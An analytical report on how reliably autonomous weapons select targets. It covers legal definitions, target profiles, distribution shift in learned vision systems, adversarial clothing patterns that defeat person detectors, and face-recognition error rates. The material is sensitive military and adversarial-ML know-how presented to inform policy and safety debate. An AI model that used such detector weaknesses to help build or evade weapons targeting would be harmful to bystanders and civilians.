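# How reliable autonomous weapons are when targeting criteria cannot be fixed in advance

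## What does it mean to fix a weapon's targeting criteria in advance?

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. People decide to launch it and specify beforehand what kind of thing it should strike, but they don't choose the particular missile, tank or person it hits. After launch, the weapon's software compares sensor readings with a stored description, and a close enough match triggers the strike. Its users must therefore define its targets in advance, which works well if they can complete the description before launch but badly if facts that emerge later could change who or what is a lawful target.

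Governments and humanitarian organisations agree on the core of the definition of an autonomous weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has pressed for limits on these weapons since 2015, described them as weapons that "fire themselves when triggered by an object or person" (ICRC 2021). The former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), gives the US definition as a system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means to apply force. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that this wording dates from 2012, though the Pentagon has since dropped the word "human" before "operator". A weapon can meet this definition even if an operator watches it the whole time and can switch it off.

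Diplomats have moved towards the same core more slowly, through a UN body called the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that had provisional consensus in December 2025, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target", even if a human operator set the parameters of the targets. So every user of an autonomous weapon fixes its targeting criteria in advance, well or badly, and the weapon is still autonomous. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. In November, states gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument, with no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

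The definitions differ on borderline cases. The ICRC treats landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, whereas the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) excludes mines. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because its software "locks on" to a target someone has already picked. That would exclude last-mile guidance, where a drone's pilot picks the target vehicle and software flies the final stretch.

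Fixing targeting criteria in advance requires neither artificial intelligence nor new technology. Horowitz and Kahn (2026), in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, trace the idea to 1916, when the inventor John Hays Hammond Jr. built a light-chasing "electric dog" and promised that the same principle would guide boats and torpedoes. In the 1980s the Pentagon fielded the Patriot air-defence missile and the Close-In Weapon System, a ship's gun, both able to detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. The ICRC's 2021 list of systems in use also includes "active protection" weapons, which shoot down munitions aimed at a tank, and loitering weapons, which circle until a radar switches on. At the time, the ICRC knew of no autonomous weapon in use against people apart from landmines.

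Autonomous weapons include both a forty-year-old naval gun and an AI-guided quadcopter, so no single level of reliability applies to them all. Horowitz and Kahn propose asking how autonomous a weapon is, meaning how much discretion it has in selecting and engaging targets. That is a better question than whether it is autonomous at all, and answering it requires looking at the weapon's stored description of its targets.

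### The target profile

The set of sensed features that makes a weapon treat something as a target is usually called a target profile. The features can include shape, heat or radar signature, speed, direction of travel, sound or weight. A programmer can write the targeting rule by hand, as with most existing air defences, so that the weapon fires on anything approaching above a certain speed on a certain heading. In a learned system, the software instead derives the rule from many labelled examples, such as pictures of tanks and of things that are not tanks. Its developers know which examples they used and how the rule scored in tests, but they may not know which features it relies on. The rule may also fail where the battlefield differs from the examples, a problem called distribution shift.

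The ICRC calls a target profile a "generalized proxy for a target". A sensor measures a frequency or an outline, not whether something is a lawful target. The user therefore assumes that everything matching the profile in the chosen area and period will be a lawful target.

Targeting criteria fixed in advance can lead a weapon to the wrong target in two ways. The weapon may misclassify an object, such as a bulldozer as a tank. Or it may correctly identify a truck that fits the criteria but is full of refugees. A better sensor or more training images would help with the first error but not the second.

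### From a radio signal to a person's conduct

Profiles differ in how much of the bet the user can settle before launch.

A radio emission is about the simplest targeting criterion to fix in advance. Some missiles home on radar transmissions. Before firing one, the user needs to know what the enemy's radars emit and whether any civilian transmitter in the area emits something similar. The missile then only has to find the strongest matching source in front of it. If the user has not worked out beforehand whose transmitter that could be and whether it matters, the missile will not do so.

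A user who sets a vehicle's shape as the criterion needs to know more, including how the enemy's vehicles appear to the weapon's sensor from many angles and which civilian vehicles nearby look similar. The weapon must then determine whether a muddy, half-hidden outline is a close enough match. The risk of error depends on the vehicle. The ICRC contrasts a weapon triggered by the sonar signature and movement of a military submarine with one built to strike utility trucks that soldiers have taken over. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger the first, but fleeing civilians drive the same kind of trucks that the second is built to strike.

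In legal terms, a tank is a military objective by nature and remains one whoever is driving it, while a truck is a military objective only by use, for as long as that use lasts. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and goes back to carrying civilians before the strike, with no change in its shape. For this reason, the ICRC wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature.

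A uniform can also serve as a criterion fixed in advance, if the user knows what the enemy's soldiers are supposed to wear and that they actually wear it. Machines can already match clothes to a pattern, according to the philosopher Nathan Wood in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025). But a soldier who has surrendered or is lying unconscious wears the same uniform, and the law protects such a person as *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. So even when a uniform identifies an enemy soldier, the weapon has to determine whether that soldier is still fighting.

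A single person's face may well be harder to sense, but it leaves less of the legal question open. Before launch, humans have photographs of one man and have decided that he may be attacked. The weapon must determine whether the man in front of its camera is him. This is identification, which means deciding whether something sensed is the particular person or kind of object described beforehand. The ICRC counted hand-held armed quadcopters with facial recognition among the systems that could become autonomous weapons in future. They do not fit neatly within its definition, because someone has already chosen the specific target and only the time and place remain open. That person, too, may have surrendered by the time the drone finds him.

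The last kind of profile is a person's conduct. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, which Wood says can include acts such as keeping lookout, calling in mortar fire by mobile phone, carrying supplies to combat units or laying a roadside bomb. To fix such a profile in advance, the user would need to list what hostile acts look like and every innocent act that looks the same. An ICRC example shows why no such list will be complete. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base is a lawful target during the theft if he means to help the enemy, but not if he means to sell them for his own profit, because then he is not taking part in hostilities. A camera could record identical footage of both thefts. The weapon therefore has to make a behaviour judgement, which means deciding from what a person does whether that person may be attacked. Wood accepts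 that acts like the lookout's are hard to detect and would have a cautious weapon treat such people as civilians. He also thinks that many other cases depend on whether people are armed and where they are pointing their weapons, which software can recognise.

The setting matters as much as the profile. A restricted domain has few enough relevant kinds of object, place and event that someone can list them before the weapon is used. In an open-ended situation, facts that nobody listed can change who or what is a lawful target. The same software, with the same vehicle-shaped profile, may be safe to use in an emptied stretch of desert but reckless to use on a road out of a besieged town.

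### Reliability and predictability

Reliability is how often a weapon does what its user intends. Wood's *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* shows that even a rifle has no single reliability figure. Even if reliability means only how rarely the rifle jams, it depends on where the rifle is used. The rifle will jam less often in a laboratory than in the field, less often in a temperate forest than in a swamp, and perhaps most often in a sandy desert. Reliability also depends on the user. A trained marine who clears the sand from the breech may get better results in the desert than a novice gets indoors. Wood concludes that we should ask whether a system is reliable for a given task when a particular user employs it. His desert example shows that we should also ask where it is used.

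Predictability is how well the user can foresee what the weapon will do, including how it will go wrong. It depends on who is predicting. Wood gives the example of a dog whose behaviour makes sense to its owner but baffles a stranger. He argues that a weapon nobody can predict can hardly be reliable, but a predictable weapon can still be unreliable. A radar-homing missile that flies into a civilian transmitter may be doing exactly what its designers would have predicted. Wood calls this "predictable misbehavior" and blames the person who fired the missile there.

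The ICRC is more concerned about unpredictability. It regards some as inherent in every autonomous weapon, because the user does not know which target the weapon will strike, or precisely when or where. It also points out that war adds deliberate interference to natural hazards such as sand, since an enemy will try to hack the weapon, feed it false signals or disguise its targets. Wood answers that a weapon need only be predictable enough for its mission. The two are partly discussing different things, because a user can foresee the kind of object a weapon will hit without foreseeing which one.

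Wood's account seems right as far as it goes. If reliability depends on the task, the place and the user, then a good score on a test range is weak evidence that the weapon will be reliable elsewhere. The marine can make up for the sand because he knows about sand. A skilled user can work around a weapon's known limits, but skill helps much less in circumstances that neither the user nor the designer thought of.

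### What the law asks of the person who launches it

The most relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. They bind people and states, not the weapon itself.

- **Distinction** (Articles 48 and 51). Attackers must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. They may not attack civilians unless, and for as long as, those civilians take a direct part in hostilities. Nor may they use a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective.
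- **Proportionality** (Article 51). Even against a military target, an attack is unlawful if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. An attack that kills civilians can therefore be lawful.
- **Precautions in attack** (Article 57). Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, and must choose means and methods that keep civilian harm as low as they can.
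- **Doubt** (Article 50). If it is doubtful whether a person is a civilian, that person counts as one.

Software calculates a score for how well something matches the targeting criteria instead of experiencing doubt, so somebody has to choose the score at which the weapon fires. The treaty doesn't specify one. The ICRC denies that any score would be adequate for targeting people, since that judgement depends on context, intent and cause.

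The other difficulty is timing, because the user of an autonomous weapon has to apply these rules to future strikes when activating it, while a soldier with a rifle can apply them to the person in the sights. In the ICRC's reading, the user must be satisfied that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for the whole time the weapon is active. That is feasible only for targets whose legal status is unlikely to change between activation and strike, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which people would qualify. Wood reads the same articles more permissively. He argues that distinction governs attacks, not weapons, and that the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them, so a crude weapon may be lawful on one mission and unlawful on the next. In both readings, lawfulness depends on where the weapon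 goes and what it may encounter there, but they disagree about whether any mission against people can be lawful.

Much of that disagreement is over three factual claims. The first is that learned systems perform well only in restricted domains, where developers could collect examples of nearly everything the weapon will meet. The second is that identifying a person is easier than judging his behaviour, so a weapon might find a described man in a crowd but be unable to tell what he is doing there. The third is that a robot on a predictable mission can be as safe as an artillery shell. A crew shelling an isolated trench makes no further judgements about who is in it after firing, and Wood sees no reason to require more of a robot confined to the same trench for the same few minutes.

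## Why do learned systems work in restricted domains and fail outside them?

A learned system's reported accuracy is an average over the kind of examples its developers had. In a restricted domain, they can collect examples of nearly everything the weapon will encounter, so this average predicts its accuracy in the field fairly well. In an open-ended situation they can't, and the prediction may be slightly or severely wrong. In recent experiments on aerial and radar images, systems that all scored above 95% on familiar images lost from about five to more than seventy percentage points on unfamiliar ones.

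### How training works

Take software that has to name the vehicle in a picture. People first collect pictures and label each one with the right answer. The software is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, known as weights, which turns the pixels into a score for each kind of vehicle. A training program runs a batch of pictures through the formula, measures how far the scores are from the labels, and nudges each weight in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After thousands of batches it has found weights that make this quantity small:

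average error = (1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here x is a picture, y is its label, f(x) is the software's answer, L is the penalty for a wrong answer and n is the number of pictures. A detector learns in the same way, but it has to find objects as well as name them, so it also learns to draw a box around each one, with an added penalty for misplaced boxes.

Developers measure accuracy on pictures held back from training, to guard against software that has merely memorised its examples. But the held-back pictures usually come from the same cameras, places and months as the rest. Both sets then follow one distribution, p(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of picture and label, and the test estimates accuracy only for that distribution. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, point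 out that developers often assume the data encountered in use will follow the same distribution, which is called the closed-world assumption.

Because training minimises the average error, rare cases also have little influence. If ambulances make up one in ten thousand pictures, software that misclassifies every ambulance loses only a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy. The training program will also use any feature that lowers the error, even if it has nothing to do with the vehicle.

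None of this matters much when the closed-world assumption is roughly true. MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten kinds of military vehicle, has been the main benchmark for recognising vehicles by radar for over 25 years. In its standard test, the training images were taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and the test images at 15 degrees. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) found that a modern network names the right vehicle 99.1% of the time.

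Makers of self-driving cars try to keep the assumption true by writing down an "operational design domain", the conditions for which they claim the car is safe. This is roughly equivalent to a weapon's restricted domain. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a sign detector built for Europe. Chinese signs are outside its domain, so its developers don't claim that it can recognise them. But it may also fail to recognise a rare European sign, which is inside the domain, because few pictures of that sign were available for training. Developers therefore need examples from all over the domain as well as a clear boundary around it. A carmaker can at least keep its cars on the roads it has studied, whereas an army often has to fight where the enemy is.

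### Three ways the field can differ from the examples

Hodge and colleagues define three kinds of distribution shift, according to which part of p(x, y) changes.

In a *covariate shift*, the distribution of images, p(x), changes, but the probability of each label for a given image, p(y|x), stays the same. New weather is an obvious battlefield example. A tank under snow is still a tank, but summer training footage contains few images like it. According to *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), existing image datasets for detecting drones often cover seasons and bad weather too thinly to prepare a detector for them.

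In a *label shift*, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same, so each kind of thing looks as it did before but the mix is different. Suppose a detector flags 95% of soldiers and wrongly flags 5% of civilians. On a training area where half the people are soldiers, 95% of its alarms are right. In a town with 100 soldiers and 1,900 civilians, it flags 95 soldiers and 95 civilians, so half of its alarms are wrong, even though it can tell soldiers from civilians as well as before. A user who knows the new mix can require a higher score before the weapon fires, but the detector will then miss more soldiers. But in a town under attack, the mix may change by the hour as people flee.

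In a *concept shift*, the distribution of inputs, p(x), stays the same, but the probability of each label given an input, p(y|x), changes. For example, the pickup trucks on a certain road belonged to farmers last month, and this month some of them carry fighters, but the trucks look the same. Software trained on last month's data will keep labeling them all as farmers' trucks, and its old test score will not reflect the new errors.

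Real deployments usually combine these kinds of shift, but most experiments measure covariate shift because it's the easiest to arrange. Its effect on performance varies widely. The drop was relatively mild in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, where Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained three networks to classify scenes in aerial photographs, then tested them on photographs from two other collections, using only the categories the collections shared. The networks scored 97 to 99% on the familiar collection and 84 to 93% on the others. A change of sensor can reduce performance more. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), a detector scored 0.459 (out of 1) after a move between camera systems, compared with 0.690 for the familiar-footage baseline.

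Shaya's radar experiments found one of the more severe drops in accuracy. They used ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of images covering 40 kinds of civilian vehicle in five settings. The network trained on images taken on sandstone and bare soil, and it correctly named 96.8% of vehicles in new images from those two settings. In a factory area, a city and woodland, it correctly named only 22.8%. Random guessing would have scored about 2.5%, so some of what the network learned carried over, but not much. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the paper describing the collection, also reports this weakness and singles out woodland clutter as especially hard for networks trained on simple backgrounds.

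The tasks at the two extremes differ in difficulty. Telling a beach from a car park requires only coarse features, which still work when the camera changes, while telling one of 40 vehicles from the other 39 requires fine ones. A weapon that has to tell an army truck from a civilian one probably faces a task closer to the vehicle case.

### What more data can fix

The standard remedy for a covariate shift is to train on more images, which works if they show the new conditions. If the tank detector fails in snow, its developers can add images of tanks in snow. But each further gain in accuracy takes more new images than the last. In the ATRNet-STAR tests, accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of training images grew by the same factor, so if one gain takes a doubling of the images, the next gain of that size takes another doubling.

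The choice of training images also matters a great deal. Shaya always trained the network on 230 radar images of each kind of vehicle and varied only the radar's downward viewing angle. Accuracy depended mostly on how far the test angle was from the nearest training angle. It averaged 57% at a gap of 15 degrees, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees, compared with 83 to 89% for networks tested at the single angle they were trained on. Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't help, and images from a distant angle could even reduce accuracy because they replaced useful ones. The result might be different with more images, but Shaya didn't test that.

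*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026), by a consortium of European defence companies and research institutes, found much the same with cameras. The researchers tested publicly available detectors both as published and after extra training on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities. They used 3,316 frames of people and vehicles, including Soviet-designed tanks, filmed at a military site in France and a test facility in Norway. They scored the detectors by average precision, which rises when a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. For one detector, the extra training increased the score on aerial footage from 17.5% to 27.1% but lowered it on ground footage from 26.9% to 18.9%.

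So developers need data from the place of use, or something close to it, and before a war they may have none. One way to manage with less is to generate artificial aerial pictures in the style of the new region. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), whose team included US Army researchers, did this in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* and improved vehicle detection by 4 to 23% over training on the old region alone. Their method still needs real pictures from the new region, each labelled to show whether it contains a vehicle. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), many adaptation techniques can't run without pictures from the new region, and those that can remain underdeveloped.

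The pickup trucks are a different kind of problem, because another million pictures from last month would only reinforce what the system learned about the trucks fighters were using then. New pictures with current labels would help until the fighters changed vehicles again, but to label them, someone would first have to find out which trucks the fighters were currently using, and that is the task the weapon is meant to automate.

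Even with up-to-date labels, a system cannot always tell targets from non-targets. Suppose that three in every ten trucks on the road carry fighters and that nothing visible sets those three apart. The best possible software, with unlimited data, would give each truck a 30% chance of carrying fighters. If the weapon's threshold is below 30%, it strikes all ten, seven of them wrongly. If the threshold is higher, it strikes none. Only a different sort of information, such as a record of where each truck had been, could separate them. The ICRC's proposal to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature makes statistical sense because the probability that an object is a target given its appearance, p(y|x), barely changes for a tank.

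### Objects that are not on the list

Most classifiers choose from a closed list. If the list is tank, howitzer and army truck, the software can only output one of those three, so it will probably label an ambulance as an army truck. Detectors have some protection because they can also return nothing, but they learn when to do so from examples, and they may either ignore an object missing from those examples or give it one of the listed labels. The thermal detectors mentioned above consistently labelled aircraft as drones, even in the kind of footage they were trained on.

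The confidence score doesn't reliably reveal the mistake. An ordinary classifier's last step converts the raw scores into percentages that add up to 100 across the list. If the ambulance resembles an army truck far more than it resembles a tank or a howitzer, "army truck" may get 97%, and a weapon set to fire above 90% would fire. That percentage compares the items on the list with one another and doesn't measure whether the object belongs on the list at all.

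Almansour and Tonguz found that a network's confidence was of limited help in recognizing unfamiliar inputs. One of their networks dropped from 98% accuracy on familiar photographs to 84% on an unfamiliar collection. When they used its confidence to tell the two collections apart, a randomly chosen familiar photograph scored higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Engineers have built dedicated detectors of unfamiliar inputs, but these also have weaknesses.

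Armies compare radar images with a reference library, which might hold most vehicles from every angle but a few from only some angles. Shaya built such a library, in which 30 vehicles had images from the test angle and another ten had images only from an angle 45 degrees away. The network named the ten correctly 9% of the time. When no vehicle had images from the test angle, its accuracy was 22.4%. Filling most of the library made the network worse at identifying the vehicles left out, apparently because it treated the look of the new angle as evidence for one of the vehicles it had already seen from there. It gave 89.5% of the images of the ten vehicles the name of one of the other 30. Shaya calls these confident identifications, but the published figures don't measure the network's confidence.

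This is dangerous in practice because the network did fairly well on the 30 vehicles in the library, with 68.6% correct. An officer who checked it against those vehicles would find that it more or less worked at that angle.

Errors that testing misses are more worrying than those it reveals, because soldiers can watch for errors they know about. In Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, the journalist Kelsey Atherton describes a company's demonstration in October 2020. An executive boasted that the targeting software could tell military from civilian vehicles, while the video on show marked a person walking through a car park and a tree as identical targets. Anyone who had seen the video would know to watch for that error.

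### Background cues

Training favours any feature that lowers the error, so software can learn to recognise the ground around a target instead of the target. Shaya checked for this by blacking out the vehicles. On MSTAR, a network given only a thin frame of ground from the edge of each image still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The ground evidently differed enough between vehicle types to give them away. Radar researchers had reported the problem as early as 2004, but others continued to publish high scores on MSTAR for two decades.

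The newer collection, which was supposed to be better, has the same flaw. With the vehicles blacked out, a network still picked the right one of 40 in 63.3% of cases. The background then hurt accuracy in unfamiliar settings. The network that fell to 22.8% reached 30.8% when Shaya trained and tested it on the vehicles alone.

That is an improvement of eight points out of the 74 lost, so background cues explain only a small part of the collapse. Even a network that was shown nothing but vehicles got more than two thirds of them wrong in new surroundings. Shaya's experiment doesn't establish what explains the rest, but one candidate is the radar image of the vehicle itself, which is less stable than a photograph. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists several things that alter the echo, including the vehicle's configuration, its materials, the position of its moving parts,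 anything covering it and the radar's own settings.

### An enemy who wants the software to fail

Average accuracy is a worse guide to how a detector will perform against an enemy than to how it will perform in bad weather, because an enemy chooses disguises that work. A detector that is right 99% of the time on undisturbed pictures may be wrong every time on the kind an enemy has learned to produce. Camouflage is the oldest such disguise, and insurgents also dress and drive like everyone around them. In a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, which Popular Science describes, Arthur Holland Michel warned about false data too. For instance, a scout robot might read its position from a nearby phone mast, and an enemy who tampered with that signal could make it mark the wrong street as safe.

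*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, October 2026) tested eleven models to see what kind of error such deception produces. Five were small vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures and are compact enough for a robot's onboard computer. Each model had to draw a box around the only person in a picture, who wore a pattern designed to defeat it. To be sure that the pattern caused the failure, the researchers counted only pictures in which the model had found the same person wearing a plain grey patch instead. They sorted the failures by whether the model drew no box, a box around the pattern or a box around something else.

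On unfamiliar scenes, some models less often failed to draw a box and more often drew one in the wrong place. On everyday photographs, the vision-language model InternVL3-2B failed in 57.7% of cases, nearly always by drawing no box. On 999 unfamiliar street scenes filmed from a moving car, it failed in 35.4% of cases. It drew no box in 4.6% and drew one around something that was neither the person nor the pattern in 29.5%. Grounding DINO Tiny, a detector that searches for whatever the user names in words, failed at almost the same rate on both sets, 63.6% and 62.1%, but the share of cases with no box fell from 49.4% to 8.8% and misplaced boxes became its main failure. The three conventional detectors, which recognize only a fixed list of object types, still mostly returned nothing, and the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-2B never left out a box on either set.

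Later software can detect a missing box, but a misplaced one looks just like a correct one, and some of these models supply no confidence score with it. In a weapon, a missing box would mean a missed target, but a misplaced box could send the weapon towards a bystander.

The experiment has some limits as evidence about weapons. Liang and colleagues added the patterns to the pictures digitally instead of photographing physical ones, and they assumed an attacker with complete access to the model. They also prepared the patterns on everyday photographs, so the street scenes were outside the domain of both the model and the attack, and some of the change may come from the attack rather than the model.

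### Do large pretrained models already know enough?

A good objection to all this is that if few things are new to a model, it may not matter that nobody listed them in advance. The networks in many of these experiments learned from a few thousand or tens of thousands of pictures. Companies now train much larger models on hundreds of millions or even billions of captioned pictures from the web before anyone adapts them to a task. Those pictures include snow, ambulances and pickup trucks from most angles. Some of these models also have no fixed list of categories, because the user types in what to look for.

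Some of the best evidence for this reply comes from the scores Liang and colleagues recorded before applying any pattern. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which each model drew a correct box around the person.

| Model | Type | Everyday photographs | Unfamiliar street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETRv2 | closed-list detector | 94.2 | 65.8 |
| YOLO26s | closed-list detector | 95.5 | 75.5 |
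| Grounding DINO Base | detector prompted in words | 100.0 | 90.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | vision-language model | 99.4 | 90.3 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | vision-language model | 96.1 | 87.8 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | vision-language model | 97.4 | 86.7 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | vision-language model | 94.8 | 51.1 |
| InternVL3-2B | vision-language model | 98.7 | 27.6 |

Three of the five vision-language models handled the street scenes clearly better than the closed-list detectors did, and the other two did worse. Qwen3-VL-2B and InternVL3-2B are the same size and scored within a point of each other on everyday photographs, but on the street scenes one kept nine tenths of its accuracy while the other kept just over a quarter. A buyer who had seen only the scores on everyday photographs couldn't have predicted that difference.

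The comparison may also make the vision-language models look better than they are. Every picture contained exactly one person, so a model that always draws a box was never penalized for detecting someone who wasn't there. The closed-list detectors' boxes counted only if they reached 50% confidence. The test therefore couldn't measure false alarms, which in a weapon are the errors that kill bystanders.

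Other results also favour larger models. In the military test by Liezenga and colleagues, bigger models beat smaller ones, and two of the best performers were trained on larger and more varied datasets than most. Among the aerial scene classifiers, the largest model's performance fell least on unfamiliar datasets. But the best score in the military test was only 29.3%, even though the detectors had to label objects only as "person" or "vehicle" and did not have to distinguish a tank from a van. Some of the shortfall was harmless, as when a detector drew its box around a tank but left out the gun barrel. Most of the models did reasonably well on people who filled a large part of the frame. All of them did poorly on small objects seen from the air, and none reached 10% on a stricter version of the score. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that training on military data is still crucial.

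The view from above seems to be the main obstacle. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) tested five detectors that accept typed object names, using 3,592 aerial images. The best detector found about a quarter of the objects, and 69% of its detections were false. A large version of Grounding DINO, the family that did well on street scenes, found only 218 of 86,558 objects when it had to look for all 80 categories at once. The gap between its result and the street-scene result is very large, though the two aren't directly comparable because finding one person in a street is a much easier task.

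Tsourveloudis then gave Grounding DINO the categories each picture contained, about three on average, and its overall score rose roughly fifteenfold. This illustrates why restricted domains help, since the same software does far better when someone has narrowed down what it might encounter. Tsourveloudis's conclusion that confusion between categories is the main problem seems too strong, because the detector still missed about 96% of the objects even with the right categories supplied.

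Fang and colleagues had also found that general vision-language models, including a version of Google's Gemini, were poor at saying whether an aerial picture contained a car. They tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. *The Gap Is in the Geometry* (2026), a review of aerial video research, concludes that altitude, viewing angle, object size and the length of time involved govern accuracy, and that "scale buys little". This seems to conflict with the finding that bigger models did better on military footage. Both could be true if model size helps with targets that are large in the frame but does little for a vehicle that covers a few dozen pixels.

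Pretraining on radar images doesn't guarantee success either. Shaya repeated the radar tests with SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 of them. It did no better in new settings, scoring 16.8% against 22.8% for a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. It also relied more on the background, recognising 79.2% of MSTAR vehicles with the vehicle blacked out, compared with 73.3% for the other network. Other researchers, using a different training recipe, had found the radar model slightly ahead in new settings, so it is uncertain which model is better, but neither recipe brought the radar model above 20% in those settings.

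General knowledge helps a model handle objects that its developers forgot to list. But the model can't use that knowledge to work out who borrowed a particular pickup truck this morning, because nothing in the picture shows it.

Weapons also have to carry their computers, and a small drone can spare little weight or power for one. The best detector in Tsourveloudis's test has 428 million parameters and processed 8.5 pictures a second. Grounding DINO processed 3.2, so a drone flying at 30 metres a second would cover more than nine metres between pictures. The two detectors that processed over 50 pictures a second were small enough to be practical, but found no more than 2% of the objects. A drone could instead send its pictures to a larger model on the ground, but it would then depend on a radio link, which an enemy can jam.

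## Can a weapon reliably find one described person?

A weapon sent after one described person has an easier task than one looking for trucks that carry fighters, because humans have already decided that the person may be attacked and the software only has to recognise him. It can do this very reliably if it has a good view of a few people, but most of its matches may be wrong if it has a poor view of a large crowd.

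The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that no autonomous weapon decides whom to kill, since it only executes targeting rules that people gave it. That description fits the hunt for one man especially well, but it fits a profile such as "armed man near the road" less well, because the programmer had no particular person in mind. Choosing the one man can also be slow work, since targeting decisions may occupy hundreds of people for months before a drone crew acts on them, as Schraagen notes in *Bounded Autonomy*.

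The stored description can be of a place, a vehicle, a face or a gait (way of walking). A place is the easiest to match because buildings don't move, but the person may have left. A vehicle tends to move with the person, but from above it may look like others of the same model and colour. Face and gait stay with the person, and researchers have measured how well software recognises both, testing face recognition most thoroughly.

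### One comparison or thousands

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-recognition software on photographs that the developers never see. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by one of the scientists who run the tests, describes how the software works. It finds the face in a picture, aligns it and converts it into a string of numbers called a template. It then compares two templates and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the software treats the two pictures as showing the same person.

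Raising the threshold reduces false matches, where the software accepts a stranger, but increases misses, where it rejects the right person. Either error rate therefore means little without the other.

In one-to-one matching, the software compares one person with one record, as when someone unlocks a phone or goes through a passport gate. In one-to-many matching, it compares one picture with a whole database, as when police search millions of mugshots for a suspect. A weapon looking for one man in a crowd does something in between, because it compares a single template with every face it sees. Each comparison is one-to-one, but there may be thousands of them, and each could produce a false match. If the weapon carries templates of ten men, it compares every passer-by with all ten, which creates more chances of a false match.

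A weapon that picked the closest match in a crowd, without applying a threshold, would find someone to strike even if its target had left the country, because software in this mode always returns a candidate, however weak the resemblance. According to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*, the company Keyless ranked the right person first in 99.93% of one-to-many searches through 1.6 million mugshots, using poor webcam pictures, and placed eleventh. But those searches were all for people in the database. NIST calls this mode "investigation", since a human reviews the candidates. An autonomous weapon has to use what NIST calls "lights out" identification, where the system applies a threshold and its answer stands.

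### From posed photographs to drone video

Even middling face recognition software now does well with good photographs. In NIST's one-to-one results from March 2026, the algorithm ranked 112th out of more than 350 on photographs taken at border crossings missed 1.08% of true matches when the threshold allowed one false match per million comparisons, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. In one-to-many searches of 12 million mugshots, the best algorithm listed in Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* missed 0.12% of the people it should have found and returned false matches in three of every 1,000 searches for people who weren't on file.

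That second figure dates from about 2023, and the leading systems have probably improved since. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced in August that it had come first in the 12-million test and had cut its errors in matching visa photographs to border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. It didn't give the error rates themselves.

Grother's view is roughly that face recognition is a solved problem under the right conditions. The software must be recent, the reference photograph must not be too old, and the new picture must fall within what he calls the "capture envelope", which covers conditions such as lighting, blur, resolution and head angle. The envelope in his talk allows the head to turn or nod only five degrees from straight ahead, though good software can often recognize faces outside it. Grother added his 2004 portrait to a database of 12 million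 other people and searched for himself with ten algorithms. They ranked him first, with high scores, from pictures of him in full profile or in shadow, but failed on a few others. However, the test covered only one man, with a fine reference portrait, and NIST ran the software on its own computers.

Bad pictures can also cause false matches, not just misses. Grother shows that a face only 32 by 24 pixels produced a high similarity score with a picture of somebody else, and that turning the head increased both kinds of error. So if an army sets its threshold using passport photographs and then flies the weapon over a town, the software may match more strangers to the target than the army expects.

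The false-match rate also depends on who the strangers are. Grother presents results for one algorithm at a fixed threshold, nominally set for three false matches per 100,000 comparisons. Among men aged 20 to 35, the software falsely matched different men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons, and different men born in Ghana about once in 1,550. Global average rates are lower than both because they include easy comparisons between people of different ages, sexes and origins. A weapon looking for a young man in his home town would mostly have to make harder comparisons.

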